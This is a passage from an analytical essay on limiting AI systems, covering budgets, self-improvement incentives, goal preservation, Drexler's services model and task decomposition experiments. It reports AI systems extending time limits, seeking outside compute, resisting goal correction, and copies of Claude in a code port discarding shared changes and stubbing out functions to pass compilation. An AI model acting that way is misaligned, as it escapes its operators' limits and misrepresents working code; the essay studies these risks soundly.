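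All attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run at the intended limit. Each solution found within the limit cost about $10,000, and each of the three further solutions cost more than $65,000. The $65,000 figure overstates the cost of finding a new solution, because some of the extra money went on solving problems 74 and 126 again.

These results show that a modest limit can leave room for serious mathematics but can also exclude important results that cost only slightly more. They don't show how much the limit reduces capability overall, because Epoch didn't run the test without one. A $300 limit is also much stricter for a Lean proof than for an argument that a mathematician would accept. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which took 18 pages in ordinary language.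 The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an established theorem that was missing from Lean's library. Some failed attempts may have included a correct idea that Astra couldn't formalise within the limit.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026), which counts solutions from any source, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. Many of these solutions were in OpenAI's October release. If those took about three hours of reasoning each, the average for that release, a better model cheaply solved problems that Astra had failed to solve despite hundreds of dollars and repeated attempts.

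However, this average covers only the successes. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said which of the roughly 4,000 problems its agents failed to solve. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the company used about 12,000 hours of reasoning to get 372 results, or about 32 hours per result.

Money and working time also limit different things. In the benchmark run, all of Astra's failed attempts reached the spending limit before the 72 hours were up. A time limit alone would have restricted computation much less, since an operator can run many copies at once. OpenAI's 10,000 agents may have used as much as a century of agent time in their 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. For the ministry, the month may matter more than the million dollars, because extra money can't make cells grow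 faster.

### An enforced budget and an aim to use little

Epoch enforced its budget from outside. Astra could do what it liked with the $300, and the attempt ended when the money ran out. If $C(\pi)$ is the cost of a policy and $B$ is the budget, an optimiser in this position chooses

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le B.$$

Nothing here rewards it for finishing with money left over. A system that aims to use little counts the cost as part of its own objective, like the broom that pays a price for each check:

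$$\max_{\pi}\ \big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] - \lambda\, C(\pi)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of effort.

An enforced budget and a penalty for each experiment can lead to very different behaviour on the same task. Suppose each experiment yields a molecule with a random quality between 0 and 1, and the ministry will use the best one. An optimiser with an enforced budget of 50 experiments does all 50, and its best molecule has an average quality of 0.98. Now suppose instead that each experiment subtracts 0.02 from the system's score. The system should continue only while the expected improvement is greater than 0.02. If its best molecule so far has quality $z$, the next experiment improves on it by $(1-z)^2/2$ on average, which equals 0.02 when $z = 0.8$. So it stops at the first molecule above 0.8. This takes five experiments on average, a tenth as many as before, and gives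 an average quality of 0.9, which is 0.08 lower.

Achille and Soatto treat the general case as a "Pandora's box" problem, in which an agent pays to open boxes of unknown value and must decide when to stop. There is an exact rule for this if the agent can forecast what further effort will bring. They add that the right balance depends on the user's needs, so training can't fix it in advance. In research, the forecast is the hard part. Astra's failed attempts at Erdős's problems all continued to the spending limit. To save money, an agent would have had to recognise which problems were hopeless, and it might also have abandoned problem 1 after spending $300.

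An enforced budget works whatever the system's goals are. If a system's aim to use few resources is badly specified, it may ignore harm to other people, as Mickey's broom could. But a system that tries to spend a billion dollars still stops at $300 if someone else controls the account. This protection depends on an accurate meter. One wrong price in Epoch's meter allowed nearly twice the intended spending, though Astra did not try to cheat.

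An enforced budget also gives a system more reason to seek outside resources. If it has used up its budget and still has no answer, another hour on someone else's computer could be very useful, and that hour wouldn't count against the budget. Some AI systems have tried to extend their time limits. A system that takes into account all the resources it uses, including other people's, has less reason to seek more, although it may still spend part of its budget on improving itself if this reduces the resources needed for the rest of the task.

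The more serious weakness is that an enforced budget limits computation but not its effects. A system needs about as much computation to ask a supplier for a price list as to persuade a hospital to double a dose. For a few cents, it can also start a program on another computer, and the program will keep running after the budget runs out. Astra could do neither in Epoch's test because its environment had no network connection. With an email account and access to a bank, it could have done far more damage without exceeding the same $300 budget.

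A small budget rules out harmful plans that take a long search to find or many steps to carry out. But this protection weakens as models improve, because each dollar pays for more capable work. A ministry that wanted the same protection each year would have to keep lowering the budget, and would lose the benefit of better models.

Stopping a system when its money runs out can also cause harm. A theorem prover that stops early leaves an unfinished proof and hurts nobody, but a system running the ministry's laboratory might stop with a reaction still heating or patients halfway through a trial. The ministry would have to set aside part of the budget for an orderly shutdown and tell the system how much money it has left before it runs out.

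## Self-improvement as a step in solving a problem

A system with a fixed budget can use part of it to get better at its task. If the ministry's system has 100 hours of computing time, it might use the first 10 to write a faster program for predicting how molecules bind, and then run that program for the other 90.

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. A change to a system's own software or hardware can help with everything it does afterwards, while an ordinary action may help only once. Omohundro concluded that systems will be highly motivated to look for such changes. This applies even when the goal is very modest. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) gives the example of a chess player, which should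 try to improve its algorithms because that can help it play better.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) also explains why he thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. If designers block access to the system's code, the block becomes another obstacle to get round. If they give the system an aversion to changing its own code, it can build a second agent to run the improved version, or add a layer of software on top of the old code and change only that layer. Mickey's broom could get round a penalty on effort in the same way.

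Omohundro was describing powerful systems that understand their own design and have a long future in which to benefit from improving it. He wrote that an improved system performs better "forever", so a system that stops after 100 hours has much less to gain from improving itself.

### When it pays

Suppose that a system has $B$ hours and can spend $s$ of them on making itself $m$ times as fast. In the remaining time it does as much work as the old version would do in $m(B-s)$ hours, so the improvement pays if

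$$m(B-s) > B, \quad\text{that is,}\quad s < B\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

With $B = 100$ and $m = 1.5$, an improvement pays if it takes less than about 33 hours. One that takes ten hours gives the equivalent of 135 hours of work. (The second laboratory, which doubled output, is the case $m = 2$.)

A smaller budget rules out slow improvements. With 20 hours instead of 100, the limit falls to 6.7 hours, so the ten-hour improvement is no longer worthwhile. Uncertainty also lowers the limit. If the improvement has only an even chance of working, and otherwise changes nothing, the average speed afterwards is 1.25 and the limit for the 100-hour budget falls from 33 hours to 20. But some incentive remains with any budget, because a quick enough improvement is always worthwhile.

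This calculation assumes that more work is always better. With a bounded goal, it matters whether the system can finish without improving itself. If the drug needs 60 hours of work, a satisficer can just do the work. If it needs 120, the system can't finish within 100 hours at its present speed. At 1.5 times that speed, the work takes 80 hours, which leaves up to 20 for the improvement. A satisficer therefore has a reason to improve itself when its budget is slightly too small for the task that it wouldn't have with a generous budget.

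A system can also improve itself several times. The table shows two hypothetical cases in which each improvement takes ten of the 100 hours. In one case, every improvement multiplies the speed by 1.5. In the other, the gain halves each time, from 50% to 25%, 12.5% and so on.

| Improvements | Hours left | Work done, steady gains | Work done, shrinking gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
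| 1 | 90 | 135 | 135 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 150 |
| 3 | 70 | 236 | 148 |
| 5 | 50 | 380 | 116 |
| 7 | 30 | 513 | 71 |
| 9 | 10 | 384 | 24 |

If the gains shrink with each improvement, the system should stop after two, but if they stay steady, it does best by spending at least 70 of its 100 hours improving itself. The budget still ends the process, but by then the system is 17 times as fast as the one the ministry approved.

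The value of an improvement therefore depends on what happens to the improved version after the job. If the ministry deletes it and starts the next job with the original, the gains can't build up. If the ministry keeps it for 50 jobs of 100 hours each, a 50% improvement is worth up to 1,667 hours of effort. Those later benefits matter to the system's owner even if the system's objective ends with the present job and so excludes them.

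### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical system that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solver and a program that searches for proofs, initially by a version of Levin's universal search. The proof searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the cost of every computation. It looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now is better than leaving the code alone. A typical measure of "better" is the expected reward from the present step $t$ to the end of the machine's life at step $T$:

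$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right].$$

When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace the proof searcher too.

Schmidhuber proved that, given its axioms and resources, the machine doesn't miss a better rewrite by accepting the first small improvement it finds. A proof that the machine should switch now must show that switching is better than leaving the code alone, which includes the option of searching for longer and perhaps finding a better rewrite later.

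The Gödel machine shows that very thorough self-improvement is compatible with a bounded lifetime. As the end of that lifetime, $T$, approaches, fewer rewrites can justify the time they take, and eventually none can. But Schmidhuber's formula also allows for actions that extend the machine's life. Designers who want a real deadline must therefore write a fixed date into the objective, because an objective that runs until the machine stops would reward it for staying on.

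The machine must ignore any improvement that it can't prove to be useful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that some truths can't be proved from a given set of axioms, but in practice a lack of time is the greater problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible to prove without restrictive assumptions that a change to a realistic AI system will help. Their example is a software-testing tool designed for one setup, which may confuse an agent in another. Nobody can derive that effect from axioms about the hardware, so developers have to try the change and measure the result.

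### Whether the goal survives

A system that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goal, and lose the limits its designers put there. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their goals, because a successor with different goals would do little to achieve the current ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this is true. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which policy or utility function to have at the next step.

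The result depends on how the agent evaluates its future. A hedonistic agent, as they call it, scores each future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so its best choice is to adopt a function that gives every outcome the top score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type in a new utility function, and it then no longer needs to win at chess. An ignorant agent keeps its present utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could never change. It is therefore indifferent between harmless and ruinous changes to itself, and may damage itself by accident.

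A realistic agent avoids both mistakes. It scores the future with its present utility function $u_t$, and it predicts that its successor will follow the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$:

$$Q_t = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V_t$ is the value of the rest of the future by the agent's present standards. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. It can still rewrite itself to run faster.

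The theorem implies that self-improvement alone would not turn a bounded goal into an open-ended one. If a goal gives no value to anything after the delivery date, a successor that is optimal by that goal has no more reason to plan beyond the date than the original had. But a realistic agent also resists having its goal changed by other people. If the ministry discovers that one of its four safety tests is worthless, the system has a reason to stop the ministry from correcting the goal. The theorem also covers only optimal agents. A satisficer accepts any successor that is good enough, which is why Armstrong worried that it might turn itself into a maximiser.

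Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when an agent is only nearly optimal. Suppose that its choices are within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible discounted utility when it starts. After $t$ steps in which it could modify itself, its expected loss from then on can be as large as about

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

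With a discount factor of 0.9, the most an agent can gain or lose is 10. An error of 0.01 can allow a loss of 0.1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 67, because the agent gives a disaster at step 67 less than a thousandth of the weight it gives the same disaster today. A rewrite that leads to such a disaster can therefore look like a tiny mistake to the agent.

Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous in this respect. If an agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, its loss is at most 0.2 at any time, however often it rewrites itself. The error can't grow because the agent never adopts a successor that looks worse by its own nearly correct utility function. Tětek and colleagues found the same pattern for an agent with a slightly inaccurate model of the world.

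The exponential loss is a worst case, for an agent that can make any change to itself at any moment and has nobody to correct it. It also depends on discounting. In a 100-hour job where every hour counts equally, $\gamma$ is 1 and the formula gives a possible loss of only $\varepsilon$ throughout. Tětek and colleagues leave such finite, undiscounted tasks to later research, but their basic argument seems to carry over, because a loss in the last hour then counts as much as one in the first. However, the objective doesn't cover anything after the last hour, so it gives a rewritten system no reason to stay harmless then, and the operators need to make sure that the system stops.

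### Whether discovery has to be open-ended

In the theory so far, self-improvement is optional. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that any AI system able to surpass people at a wide range of tasks must produce new discoveries without end.

They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs, proofs or strategies. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The series is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at $t$, there is always a harder item still to come:

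$$\text{for every } T > t \text{ there is a } T' > T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series makes any later item easier to predict:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad\text{whenever } t < t' < T.$$

An open-ended system keeps producing output that is both new to an observer and learnable. A television showing random noise doesn't qualify, because an observer soon learns the statistics of the noise and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels always shows something new, but it doesn't qualify either, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

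Hughes and colleagues argue that people and societies gain knowledge by open-ended invention, so a system that outdoes them must do the same. They doubt that training on a fixed dataset can be enough, because an observer who has learned the dataset will find nothing new in it. The system would have to propose ideas, test them against evidence and build on the results, as scientists do.

The claim concerns a system that is superhuman at almost everything, but the ministry wants one drug. The definition also covers only what a system produces, not its goal or its means. AlphaGo could only place stones on a board, yet according to Hughes and colleagues it meets the definition, because its successive strategies kept surprising expert players and teaching them something.

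Open-endedness can also be temporary. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it stays novel and learnable up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities level off after about a month of training because the world's variety and the network's capacity are limited. A research project needs new ideas only until it solves its problem.

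OpenAI's October mathematics release suggests that an AI system can build up much of what it needs before a task begins. If nearly every paper really came from a single prompt, the model did not have to make a long series of its own discoveries to solve each problem. Some proofs did rely on others in the release, however, and all of them relied on centuries of human mathematics.

Knowledge can accumulate across many systems. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes scientific progress as generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and accumulating them without end. Human researchers generate ideas, test them by experiment and store the results in libraries. Each scientist starts out knowing nothing and improves only up to a limit. Similarly, the ministry could use a series of AI systems that each read the record of earlier experiments, add one result and stop.

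This arrangement takes extra time. If each new system needs ten hours to absorb the record, 100 jobs need 1,000 hours of reading, most of which a single system with a lasting memory would avoid. It also works less well for skills that nobody can write down. But people can inspect and delete parts of a written record far more easily than parts of what a neural network has learned. Hughes and colleagues picture people and AI systems building on each other's knowledge, but warn that if the results become too complex to understand, people can no longer guide the process. By their definition, the process is then no longer open-ended for a human observer.

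### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a system that can improve itself to solve a particular problem. For a very hard theorem, it generates millions of related problems, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and learns from them by reinforcement learning.

The extra training changes AlphaProof's neural network but not the theorem, the rules of Lean or the learning method. AlphaProof's developers decide how long the training may last, and the job ends when Lean accepts a proof. The network gets better at proving statements close to one theorem but gains no new way to affect the world.

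Google DeepMind (2024) reported a silver-medal score at the 2024 Olympiad, with four of six problems solved. This score doesn't show how much the extra training contributed or that the method works elsewhere. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. For example, a medical researcher can invent a million variants of a disease, but has no program that can immediately show which treatments would cure them.

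### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. A language model modifies some of the better ones, and an evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores the results. The best programs become the starting points for the next round.

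Some of these programs are themselves used in AI development. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix-multiplication kernels, which are the low-level routines that do most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made one set of kernels 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because training involves much more than those kernels.

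AlphaEvolve did not change its own language model or search procedure in this work. People decided what it should improve and when a result was good enough. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, a human programmer writes the instructions, the first program and the evaluator. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

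AlphaEvolve benefits from faster kernels only if Google trains a new model with them and then builds that model into AlphaEvolve. Each job is bounded, and any self-improvement depends on decisions by Google's staff.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an agent that improves itself. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple programming agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program that runs the experiment picks an agent from an archive, with better odds for agents that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then takes a programming test and joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

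The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because a change that gains little now may make a better one possible later. Zhang and colleagues found that the version with the archive did better than one that always built on the latest agent. It also did better than a version in which the original agent wrote all the modifications, so the improved agents were apparently better at making further improvements.

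After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Better editing tools and ways of reviewing proposed solutions contributed to these gains. Zhang and colleagues note that SWE-bench problems were probably in the language models' training data. This could inflate both SWE-bench scores but is less likely to explain the rise between them, because the underlying model was the same throughout.

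The researchers kept the language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and set the limit of 80 rounds. They mention that a future version could train its own language model, but didn't attempt this. They also ran the agents in an isolated environment under human oversight.

Eighty rounds of self-improvement would not be worthwhile for a single task. If an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a fault and a reliable test can confirm the fix, three independent attempts raise the chance to 49%, almost as much as the whole experiment achieved. Real faults differ in difficulty, so three attempts would usually gain somewhat less. The self-improvement is worthwhile only when it helps with many later tasks. An agent can also improve during the task, which takes fewer resources. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own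 tools while solving a software problem.

The feedback also depends on the subject. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that programs better is also better at rewriting itself, which is reasonable because rewriting an agent is a programming task. Designing drugs is a different kind of task, so if the ministry's system became twice as good at chemistry, it would be no better at improving its own code unless it could also program.

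Other projects remove some of the fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers, chooses which agents to develop by how promising their whole line of descendants is. Judging the whole line is closer to the Gödel machine's emphasis on long-term benefit than scoring one agent is. It also makes a poor score today a less reliable sign that a line of agents will stay weak.

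### An agent that improves itself, or a laboratory that uses agents

AI systems can speed up AI research without any one of them improving itself. A laboratory might ask one agent to write faster kernels, another to clean training data and a third to test new designs. Its staff could then combine the results in the next model. No agent needs a goal beyond its own job. This is how AlphaEvolve contributed to Gemini. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, the agent decides what to change, although people wrote the rules for selecting agents and decided when to end the experiment.

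Relying on separate jobs helps a laboratory keep control, because it can inspect each result before using it and can stop by not assigning the next job. But limits on each job don't limit the jobs' combined effect. Each kernel has a specification and each agent has a budget, yet the laboratory's aim of building a better model has no natural stopping point, and competition gives the laboratory a reason to continue.

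How far such a process goes depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose that the first round makes research 10% faster, and that the gain in each later round, on a logarithmic scale, is a fraction $r$ of the one before. The total speed-up approaches

$$1.1^{\,1/(1-r)}.$$

Research ends up 21% faster with $r = 0.5$ and about 2.6 times as fast with $r = 0.9$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the formula puts no limit on the speedup, though there may be one in practice. For example, if experiments that AI can't shorten take up a fifth of research time, research can never become more than five times as fast.

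The Darwin Gödel Machine suggests that $r$ is above zero for programming agents, since improved agents made better modifications than the original agent. It can't show how large $r$ is for AI research as a whole, because its language model never changed. The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is also small for the start of a feedback loop, and would grow to only about 10% even with $r = 0.9$.

The ministry can develop its drug without any of this. It can rent a model that a laboratory has already improved, run it for 100 hours and then delete any changes the model made to itself. The rent, however, helps pay for the laboratory's next round of improvement.

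## Dividing a hard problem among many bounded systems

Drexler wants to organise all advanced AI as a large number of separate jobs, the way a laboratory can organise AI research. He named this arrangement Comprehensive AI Services in 2019.

A service performs one kind of task on request and delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources in a bounded time. Machine translation is one example. A very good translation system needs wide knowledge of the world, since the right word often depends on what the text is about, but its task ends when the translation is finished.

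No single service has to be generally intelligent. If the ministry needs something that no existing service can do, other services develop a new one. One might collect training data, another train the new system and a third test it, while people decide what it is for. The collection can therefore keep learning new tasks and come to do almost anything, although each service has a bounded goal and none rewrites itself or works without end. Drexler thinks this is also the most direct route to very fast progress in AI, because services can automate the tasks of AI research.

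Drexler's earlier proposal for small specialised learners kept most knowledge out of each system. The services model limits each system's task instead, so it can accommodate language models. Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but when he reviewed his ideas in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, one general model could translate, summarise and write code. He concluded that general ability makes focused roles easier to fill, because developers can adapt the same model to each one. He also granted that language models had weakened his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services, because they showed that one system can have a very wide range of abilities.

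In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to the way institutions run large projects. Several AI systems compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other AI systems. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks, each with its own authority and budget, and people revise the plan as monitoring reveals problems. He points out that human organisations have sent spacecraft to the Moon this way, although no single person understood everything.

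### Whether one part must be a general optimiser

Soares responded to a version of this proposal in a 2022 survey of alignment plans, which he warned might misrepresent the people he discussed. He thinks that if AI is split into services, either the separate systems will lack "the heart of intelligence" and be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also expects that undivided systems built elsewhere would improve rapidly and end the world before people with narrow systems could prevent it.

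Space programmes are weak evidence against Soares, because every engineer who works on one is generally intelligent. They show that a project can succeed when nobody understands all of it, but not that it could succeed if the systems working on it were much less capable than a person.

If any part has to be a general optimiser, it is probably the one that plans and divides the work. Someone has to decide which protein the ministry's project should target, which services it needs and in what order they should work. If working plans are rare, most of the search for one happens at this stage. Dividing a dangerous plan into small jobs doesn't make it safer, and may make the danger harder to see. For example, one service might order a chemical and another book a laboratory, with neither having any information about what the chemical and laboratory are for.

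Drexler responds that a planner need not be an agent. Producing a plan is a bounded task, and people can discard the plan because other planners have supplied alternatives. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he adds that a system assigned to finish a task on time and on budget should minimise its use of resources, so it has no reason to gather more. This holds only if the system's objective penalises resource use. Enforcing a budget does not by itself add that penalty.

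Competition among planners and critics helps people reject bad plans if the critics make different mistakes. Suppose two critics each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of harmful plans get past both. If the critics are copies of one model and miss the same plans, 10% get past both. Drexler therefore recommends critics with different knowledge, abilities and roles, and no memory of earlier dealings with each other. He thinks collusion is easy to disrupt under these conditions, even among superintelligent systems.

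### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Even if every part is harmless, the whole might behave like an agent. Suppose the ministry has one service that reports on the progress of its drug projects, another that gives more money to the project with the best report, and a third that commissions new services for any project with money to spend. None of them aims to make a project larger. But projects with good reports grow, whether or not the reports are true, and after a few years the ministry may be paying for a programme that is much better at attracting money than at finding drugs.

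Drexler accepts part of this worry. He expects a kind of natural selection among competing services to produce something like the pursuit of instrumental subgoals in the system as a whole. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. But he argues that the system need not maximise any single utility function, and that a badly behaved service is a different problem from a dangerous general agent. He also thinks the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a set of services need further study.

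Drexler makes a larger concession about agents that people build on purpose. The services that make such agents unnecessary would also make them easier to build, and in 2023 he wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably. He argues that such agents would offer no compelling value, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, lists when people might still want agents among the questions he has left underexplored. The services model therefore answers the claim that hard problems require a general agent better than it answers Soares's fear that someone will build one anyway.

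### Errors in a long chain

Dividing a job also creates an ordinary engineering problem, because every part is another place where the job can go wrong. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failure ruins the job. If failures are independent, the chance that all the steps succeed is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

With 500 steps, it falls to about 1 in 24,000.

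Checking each step is much more efficient than checking only the finished job. If a perfect checker rejects every faulty result and the system retries that step, a 50-step job takes about 51 step attempts and a 500-step job about 510. If the checker sees only the finished job, the 50-step job takes 2.7 complete runs on average and the 500-step job about 24,000. Dividing a long job can therefore make it more reliable, provided that someone or something can check the pieces.

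Where there is no checker, several systems can do each step and vote. With three votes and a simple majority, a step fails only if at least two votes are wrong. Even if all wrong votes agree with each other, the chance of this is

$$3(0.02)^2(0.98) + (0.02)^3 \approx 0.0012,$$

and all 50 steps succeed with a probability of 94%. Voting does nothing about mistakes that all the voters share. If one step in a hundred is of a kind that the system always gets wrong, no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 50 steps much above 60%.

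### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a far longer job, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading reasoning models did well with up to five or six disks, which take at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more.

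The researchers gave each move to a separate language model call, which contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which were passed to the next call.

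For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of solving the whole puzzle:

| Lead required ($k$) | Each answer 99.9% reliable | Each answer 98% reliable |
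|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves $s$, so the total cost grows in proportion to $s \ln s$. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which required a little over three million answers. Longer pieces would have cost much more, because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves agree. By their formula, with 99.9% reliability per move and the same lead, the total cost would be about 2.7 times higher if each call handled 1,000 moves, and about 22,000 times higher if each handled 10,000.

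The system solved the puzzle without error. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model whose error rate was comparable to those of more advanced reasoning models, and this choice saved thousands of dollars.

Shared mistakes were still a danger. The researchers discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because overlong answers were wrong about one time in ten and shorter ones only about one time in a thousand. Even so, one move took 18 votes. In the sample answers for that move, both wrong candidates came from misreading which end of a list represented the top of a peg. They counted as separate answers only because they gave different resulting positions.

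The experiment is much weaker evidence about problems that nobody knows how to solve, because the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. As they acknowledge, a short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. They wanted to test how reliably models carry out a plan, separately from whether models can think of one. Their method also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and a single wrong answer the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer from 40% to 23%.

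In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let models split up the work themselves. Some models proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, while others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards systems that can divide up problems automatically, but schoolbooks explain how to break up a long multiplication, so the models probably didn't have to discover the method.

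### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project with a real use. Sumner created Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript. It consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. In May 2026, Sumner moved it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many such errors. The move took 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, using about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of the model at a time.

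The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his estimate is not independent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed that the new version is in use by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on his computer.

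Sumner made the main decisions about how to divide the work. He chose to translate the whole program at once, file by file, and to keep its structure. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how common patterns in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Another workflow determined how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated a file, two others reviewed the translation, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong.

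Once the files existed, automatic checks supplied the next tasks. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 copies. The copies then worked through the failures in Bun's own tests. These tests are written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version as they had checked the Zig version. They contain over a million checks, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. The old program also showed how the new one should behave.

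The separate jobs still interfered with each other. Several copies of Claude ran commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes in a folder they all shared. When told to make every component compile, some copies replaced faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner corrected both problems by changing the instructions. After all the tests passed, users and developers still found 19 new faults, mostly where code looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check always runs in Zig, but Rust removes it from the released program. In one place, the removed check contained an operation that the program needed.

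Drexler advises using different kinds of critics, but the port's reviewers were copies of the same model as the translators. The compiler and the tests provided a more independent check. Soares's objection also still applies, since Sumner bounded each job but gave it to a powerful general model.

### Problems that divide well

The Towers of Hanoi and the Bun port could be divided well because a person knew the general method before the work began, and each piece had either a test or an answer that repeated attempts would agree on. Parts of the drug request are similar. Once the ministry has chosen a protein, a thousand services can each screen a batch of molecules, and a mistake in one batch doesn't affect the others.

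A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* argues that much harder problems can be divided too. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would begin with lemmas (intermediate results), each easier than the whole, and could be divided into simpler and simpler parts. A finished proof, such as the 17-million-line one in Lean, can be divided this way, but nobody could have assigned its parts to separate systems beforehand, because finding the right lemmas was much of the problem.

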